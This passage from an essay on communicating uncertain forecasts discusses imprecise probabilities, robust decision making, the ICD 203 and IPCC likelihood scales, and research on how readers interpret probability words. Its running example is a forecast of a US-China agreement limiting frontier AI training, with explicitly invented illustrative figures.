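The statistician Peter Walley explained lower and upper probabilities as prices. If a ticket pays a dollar when there is a deal, a person with a range of 5 to 20 percent would buy it for less than 5 cents and sell it for more than 20 cents. At prices in between, they need not do either. With a precise probability, the two prices are the same.

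An example published by Daniel Ellsberg in 1961 supports the use of imprecise probabilities. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on drawing red than black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than black and the second implies the reverse. Yet both choices seem sensible, since people are picking the bets whose odds they know.

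It is hard to assign an exact probability to a US-China deal. A forecaster asked whether a deal is more likely than drawing a red ball from an urn with 10 red balls in 100 may be unable to say, and would probably still be unable to say if the urn had 11 or 12 red balls. If their degree of belief were exactly 10 percent, they would judge the draw more likely than the deal once the urn had 11.

The main objection to an imprecise probability is that it can leave people without guidance even when one option is plainly better. The philosopher Adam Elga made this argument in 2010 with a pair of bets. In a version about the deal, someone who puts its probability at 5 to 20 percent can first buy a ticket for 10 cents that pays a dollar if there is a deal, and then one for 85 cents that pays a dollar if there isn't. The first ticket is worth between 5 and 20 cents to them and the second between 80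 and 95, so they may refuse both. But the two tickets together cost 95 cents and always pay a dollar, so refusing both means turning down a certain profit of 5 cents.

Defenders of imprecise probability can reply that a person who knows both offers are coming should plan for them together. This works for two bets on the same afternoon, but governments seldom know what choices they will face in three years.

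Expressing ignorance with a very wide range of probabilities is also risky, because it can prevent learning from evidence. The usual way to update imprecise probabilities is to update every distribution in the set separately. Evidence that is twice as likely if a deal is coming as if it isn't turns 5 to 20 percent into about 10 to 33 percent, which is reasonable. But someone who starts with a range from 0 to 100 percent, perhaps out of modesty, will keep that range however much ordinary evidence they see, because no finite likelihood ratio can move a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

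The indecision can be expensive for a government. Suppose it could spend $10 million on inspection equipment that would be worth $100 million if there were a deal and nothing otherwise. The purchase breaks even at a 10 percent chance of a deal, which is inside the range. Isaac Levi's rule permits any option that is best under at least one distribution in the set, so it permits the government either to buy the equipment or not to.

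### Decisions that don't need an exact figure

In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND suggested a way to choose a plan without first agreeing on probabilities. In their approach, robust decision making, analysts start with several plans, use computers to test each one in a great many possible futures, and look for the conditions in which it does badly. They then improve the plans and test them again. They leave probabilities until the end, when they ask how likely the bad conditions would have to be to make another plan the better choice.

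Suppose a government can spend a budget on inspection technology, on domestic safety rules, or half on each. Splitting the money does better than one might expect because the first money spent on each does the most good. The values are in arbitrary units. Regret is how far a choice falls short of the best choice at a given probability.

| Spending | Value if there is a deal | Value if not | Average value at 5% | Average value at 20% | Largest regret from 5 to 20% |
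|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on inspection technology | 100 | 0 | 5.0 | 20.0 | 6.9 |
| All on domestic safety rules | 10 | 12 | 11.9 | 11.6 | 8.4 |
| Half on each | 60 | 8 | 10.6 | 18.4 | 1.6 |

Splitting the budget is the best choice if the chance of a deal is between about 7 and 17 percent. At either end of the full range, another choice is better, but not by much. Officials who can't agree on a probability might well agree that it is probably between 7 and 17 percent, or that being slightly wrong would do little harm.

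This answers part of the objection to imprecise probabilities, because it gives people a reason to choose among options that the probabilities leave open. But someone still has to decide which plans to compare and how to value each outcome. Keeping the largest regret small is also only one rule, and a government that can bear more risk might prefer another.

The result also depends on the range. If the forecaster widens it to 1 to 50 percent as a precaution, the largest regret becomes 16 for splitting the budget and 11 for spending everything on inspection technology. The rule now favours putting all the money into preparing for a deal, although there is no new evidence that a deal is more likely. Forecasters tempted to widen a range by a few points at each end should remember that someone may act on it.

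### Likelihood and confidence

Two forecasters might both give a deal a 10 percent chance, one after twenty years of negotiating with Chinese officials and the other after listening to a podcast. The likelihood is the same, but the first estimate deserves more confidence because it draws on more experience. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, illustrate the difference between likelihood and confidence with a fair coin. Most people would give heads a 50 percent chance and be highly confident in that estimate.

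Confidence matters to a reader who could wait and find out more. If a 10 percent estimate is well founded, another month of research will probably leave it close to 10. If it is a guess, the same month might move it to 2 or 30, so it may be worth delaying an expensive decision.

American intelligence agencies and the IPCC both have rules for expressing likelihood and confidence. The agencies follow *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive known as ICD 203, issued by ODNI, the office that oversees them. The IPCC's rules for its scientists are in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010). Both documents attach percentages to a short list of phrases.

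| ICD 203 phrase | Probability | IPCC phrase | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 66–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Very likely | 90–100% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Virtually certain | 99–100% |

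The AI Futures Project's range of 5 to 20 percent exactly matches "very unlikely" in ICD 203. On the IPCC scale the same range is only "unlikely", because "very unlikely" stops at 10 percent. A deal with a 40 percent chance would be "unlikely" to an intelligence analyst and "about as likely as not" to a climate scientist. A report on AI that uses these words could mislead even a careful reader unless it says whose scale it follows.

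The IPCC's bands also overlap, so an event with a 5 percent chance is both "unlikely" and "very unlikely". ICD 203's bands meet only at their edges. Under the IPCC's scale, a scientist who knows only that the chance is below a third can write "unlikely". But readers will often assume that the scientist would have written "very unlikely" if the chance were below 10 percent.

ODNI tells analysts to base their confidence on the logic behind a judgement, the quantity and quality of their sources, and how well they understand the topic. It gives no formula for turning these into a level such as "high confidence". The IPCC has a more structured method. Report writers rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then combine the two into one of five confidence levels from very low to very high. Mastrandrea and colleagues insist that none of these levels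 is a probability.

Both sets of rules are meant to keep readers from confusing probability with confidence. "We have low confidence that there will be a deal" could mean that a deal is improbable, or that it is quite probable but the evidence is thin. ODNI therefore forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. According to NIU, the intelligence agencies' own university, sentences that contained both had confused senior readers. Under the IPCC's rules, reports should normally give a probability only when confidence is high or very high, and then they needn't mention confidence.

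Analysts can follow the rule and still leave their meaning unclear. A 2017 US intelligence report on Russian interference in the 2016 election concluded that President Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win. The CIA and the FBI had high confidence in this conclusion, and the National Security Agency had moderate confidence. Friedman and colleagues point out that the report included a scale of likelihood phrases but used none of them in its main judgements. Readers couldn't tell whether the National Security Agency thought the claim was less likely than the other agencies did or only thought the evidence was weaker.

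The two systems would treat a verified slowdown very differently. When evidence is limited and forecasters disagree, as they do here, Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors to say so and give neither a confidence level nor a probability. An intelligence analyst would have to choose a probability phrase, since ODNI says analysts should not avoid hard judgements to reduce the risk of being wrong. ODNI's approach is more useful here because an official who hears only "limited evidence, low agreement" can't tell whether the chance is nearer 5 percent or 50. Schneider saw the same problem in the IPCC's scenarios. The IPCC's ratings of evidence and agreement are still a good way to explain why confidence is low. More research might improve the evidence for a forecast of a deal, but the persuasion tournament suggests that more discussion may not bring forecasters much closer to agreement.

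Mastrandrea and colleagues also advise authors to assess causes and effects separately when an effect depends on an uncertain cause. A forecaster may have little idea whether there will be a deal but a much better idea of what inspectors could detect under one, and a single confidence level for the whole scenario would hide that difference.

### What readers take the words to mean

Sherman Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* recalls how he learned that readers can misjudge a probability stated in words. In March 1951 he sat on the board that approved American intelligence estimates, and it approved one saying that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds the board had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled,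 because he and his colleagues had understood the odds to be much lower.

Kent then asked the other board members what odds they had meant. One said about 20 to 80, another 80 to 20, and the rest were in between. They had all approved the same sentence, and the disagreement came out only because someone asked for numbers.

Sherman Kent and a colleague drew up a scale that assigned percentages to five phrases, from "almost certain" (about 93 percent) to "almost certainly not" (about 7 percent). They wanted to keep the word "possible", without modifiers, for things whose odds nobody could estimate. Some colleagues, whom Kent called the poets, objected that the scale gave language a "bogus precision", and he gave up hope of getting everyone to use it. Kent also saw that an analyst who thinks something important has a 30 percent chance and calls it "improbable" will sound more dismissive than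 they intend.

A vague phrase may have contributed to the disastrous Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. Before the invasion, according to Friedman and colleagues, America's military chiefs privately put the chance of success at about 30 percent, but they told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote this thought people would take it to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable.

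Psychologists have since measured how often such misunderstandings happen. David Budescu and colleagues showed people eight sentences from IPCC reports that contained phrases such as "very unlikely" and asked what probabilities the IPCC meant. One group could click on a link to the IPCC's scale, and the other saw the percentages in brackets after each phrase. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports that answers matched the scale 27 percent of the time on average with the link and 40 percent with the brackets. People opened the link only about one time in eight. In another of Budescu's studies, 21 percent of people's best guesses fell within the IPCC's bands when they saw only the words, 19 percent when they had a table, and 30 percent when they saw brackets. Readers' average guess was 44 percent for "unlikely" and 54 percent for "likely".

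Adding numbers to the IPCC's phrases therefore helps, but most readers still misunderstand them, perhaps partly because the bands overlap. Budescu and colleagues also suggest that people's existing opinions affect how they read a sentence about climate change, and the same could easily happen with a sentence about China.

Wintle and colleagues repeated the experiment with ICD 203's phrases, in sentences from American intelligence reports. They randomly assigned 924 people, just over half of them Australian, to four groups. One group saw only the phrases. The other three could also see each phrase's percentages, one by clicking on a table, one by hovering over the phrase, and one by reading them in brackets. Each person gave a lowest, highest and best estimate of the probability the report's writer meant.

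The researchers then measured how far each person's range overlapped with the official one. If someone thought "very unlikely" meant 1 to 15 percent, that range shares 10 percentage points with the official 5 to 20, and the two together span 19 points, so the overlap is 10/19, or 53 percent. The average overlap was 32 percent with the phrases alone, 39 percent with the table, 40 percent with the hover text and 66 percent with brackets. People's best estimates fell within the official range 59 percent of the time with the phrases alone and 82 percent with brackets. Fewer than half of those who had a table or hover text ever used it.

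People had the most trouble with "unlikely", and their estimates for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" varied much more than for "likely" and "very likely". The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* adds that Budescu's readers tended to overestimate low probabilities. A forecaster would use "unlikely" or "very unlikely" for a US-China deal. A forecaster who uses either phrase should put the number next to it every time, because most people won't look it up.

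### How much rounding loses

If readers need numbers, the forecaster has to decide how exact to make them. Friedman and colleagues measured how much rounding reduces accuracy, using forecasts from the IARPA tournament described earlier. They rounded each of 888,328 forecasts, made by 1,832 people on 380 yes-or-no questions, to the middle of a broader band and calculated how much worse its Brier score became. With three equal bands, estimates of 70 and 95 percent both become 83 percent. The table gives the loss of accuracy on the average question and, after the slash, on the median question.

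| Forecasts rounded to | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| ICD 203's seven bands | 0.7% / 0.9% | 6% / 2% |
| Seven equal bands | 1.9% / 1.2% | 40% / 10% |
| Three bands, like low, medium and high confidence | 12% / 7% | 236% / 55% |
| Two bands, like "we believe" or not | 31% / 22% | 562% / 142% |

Vague language wastes information. An analyst who writes only "we assess that there will be no deal" is using two bands, and even ordinary forecasters lose nearly a third of their accuracy with only two. But most people lose very little with the seven ICD 203 bands. The losses for superforecasters look enormous partly because their scores were already so good. On the average question, a 6 percent loss worsened their score from 0.093 to about 0.099.

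For low probabilities the results are more mixed. In a separate analysis of forecasts below about 14 percent, Friedman and colleagues rounded each one to about 7 percent, the middle of that range. Superforecasters lost a lot of accuracy. Forecasters as a whole lost a little on the average question but gained slightly on the median one. Under a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, rounding improved the group's accuracy on both the average and the median question. Many people who said 1 or 2 percent were evidently too confident and would have done better with a number nearer 7.

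Nobody knows whether these results apply to a deal in 2030. Forecasters in the tournament made their predictions an average of 76 days before the question closed, and none looked several years ahead. Small differences in probability are likely harder to judge over longer periods. If so, "about 8 percent" is probably as exact as anyone should be, and there is little point in publishing a figure such as 8.3 percent. Anyone who estimates 1 percent needs a particularly good argument, because they are claiming to know that a deal is only one-eighth as likely as an 8 percent estimate implies.

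### Whether admitting doubt costs trust

Many experts hesitate to publish ranges because they fear that readers will think them incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people in total. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or read that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

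People who saw the range noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure almost as much. They rated it 4.31, compared with 4.52 for the single figure, a difference small enough to be chance. The vague sentence lowered the rating to 3.51. Across all four experiments, numerical ranges slightly reduced trust in the figures but had no clear effect on trust in the people who produced them. Vague statements reduced trust in the figures more than three times as much, and slightly reduced trust in those people too.

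The researchers then tried it on the BBC News website in October 2019. Readers of a story on the British job market saw unemployment given as 3.9 percent, as "an estimated 3.9%", or as an estimated 3.9 percent with a range of 3.7 to 4.1. Among the 1,531 who answered questions afterwards, the range made the figure seem less certain but didn't measurably reduce trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist.

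These experiments tested facts about the present, with fairly narrow ranges. Readers may react worse to a forecast of 3 to 18 percent, whose top end is six times its bottom. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* describes a study in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths expressed less trust in scientists in general than those who saw a single number. Giving a range may therefore lose a forecaster some trust. But giving only a single number may lose far more if the event turns out otherwise, and the experiments suggest that vague words are the worst way to express doubt.

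### The objection of false precision

Some people think nobody should put a number on an unprecedented event. John Stuart Mill wrote that probabilities were of no real value unless they came from a large amount of reliable data. John Maynard Keynes wrote of some questions about the future, "We simply do not know." In 2007 the US National Intelligence Council explained that it expressed probabilities in words because exact numbers would suggest more rigour than it intended. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, asked what separates a 6 in 10 chance from a 7 in 10 chance apart from the analyst's greater conviction.

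The usual argument for giving a number is that a word contains the same guess in a form that is harder to check. An analyst who calls a deal "unlikely" has already judged its chance to be less than even, and so has placed it roughly on the scale from 0 to 100. Using the word doesn't make that judgement better founded, and mainly protects the analyst, who can say afterwards that "unlikely" never ruled out a deal. Officials also have to act as if they had a number. A ministry that refuses to buy the $10 million of inspection equipment is treating the chance of a deal as less than 10 percent, whether or not anyone says so.

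The reply is right about words, but the objectors are right that a bare number can mislead. The psychologist Barbara Mellers, one of Friedman's co-authors, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that concerns about false precision can be real, but that vague phrases make geopolitical forecasts less accurate. Her evidence comes from questions that closed within months and resembled others with known answers. For a verified slowdown, the case for numbers rests more on readers being able to argue with them than on proven accuracy. Someone who thinks 8 percent is too high can say which assumption is wrong, which is much harder to do with "a serious possibility".

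Kent accepted that some questions are "patently impossible" to estimate, and kept the plain word "possible" for them. A US-China deal doesn't seem to be one of these. The history of arms control, the state of inspection technology and both governments' public positions make 60 percent hard to defend, and past political surprises make 0.1 percent hard to defend too. The evidence supports a range, not a precise figure, so the forecaster should publish a rounded number with a range and explain both.

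### A model statement

Here is how a forecaster might put all this into practice. Every figure is invented to illustrate the form, and so is the author.

> As of December 2026, there is about an 8 percent chance that, by the end of 2030, the American and Chinese governments will both have accepted an agreement that limits the training of frontier AI models and lets each inspect the other's data centres. A joint declaration without inspections would not count. The author reached this estimate by combining a 20 percent chance that either government makes a serious offer in time with a 40 percent chance that the other accepts. Using 10 and 30 percent instead would give 3 percent, and using 30 and 60 would give 18. The author has low confidence in the estimate because there are few close precedents and well-informed people disagree about both governments' intentions. The author gives a 70 percent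 chance of avoiding an AI takeover by 2050 with such an agreement and 40 percent without one. The evidence for these two figures is weaker still, and part of the gap may exist because governments capable of agreeing would handle AI better anyway. If, by the end of 2028, the two governments jointly test a device that checks what AI chips are doing, the estimate for an agreement will rise to about 45 percent. If they haven't begun to discuss limits by the middle of 2029, it will fall to about 3 percent. The author supports an agreement of this kind and works for a group that campaigns for one. A colleague who opposes it checked the reasoning and would have said 4 percent.

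The first paragraph gives the chances of both success and failure, as Mastrandrea and colleagues recommend, because people react differently to a chance of success and the matching chance of failure. Confidence has its own sentence, as ODNI requires. ODNI also asks analysts to name the events that would change their judgement, and to explain how a new judgement differs from the last one they published. Any update to the estimate should therefore begin with the old figure of 8 percent and the reason for changing it.

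Disclosing a stake shows readers where to look for bias, though the author may still be tempted to shade the estimate. The colleague's 4 percent helps more, because it shows how different the estimate might have been if someone with the opposite preference had written it. The author could go further by asking several people to write down their own estimates before discussing them. Mastrandrea and colleagues recommend this to IPCC authors because groups tend to settle on a shared view and become too sure of it.

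A campaigner could turn the same estimate into something very different:

> Experts see a serious possibility of a US-China AI slowdown, with odds as high as 18 percent. The deal would give humanity a 70 percent chance of avoiding an AI takeover.

This version is misleading, even though nearly every part of it has some basis in the longer statement. The "experts" are one author who campaigns for a deal, and the 18 percent comes from that author's most hopeful assumptions. Because the forecast has no date or definition, a vague declaration in 2038 would seem to prove it right. The 70 percent appears without the 40 percent for a future with no deal, so readers can't see how much difference the deal makes, and some will remember the 70 percent as the chance that everything turns out well. An opponent could mislead just as badly by quoting only the 3 percent.

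Long statements are seldom repeated in full. Kent's office once had to produce tables of figures based on little more than assumptions, so the staff printed a warning across them in red in case someone separated the tables from the explanatory text. Hamamoto's first version of the 42 percent figure shows how easily even a careful and sympathetic reader can lose a condition. Since journalists and officials will probably quote only one sentence, the forecaster should write that sentence too: "A supporter of a US-China deal gives it about an 8 percent chance of bringing inspected limits on AI training by the end of 2030, but has low confidence in that figure."
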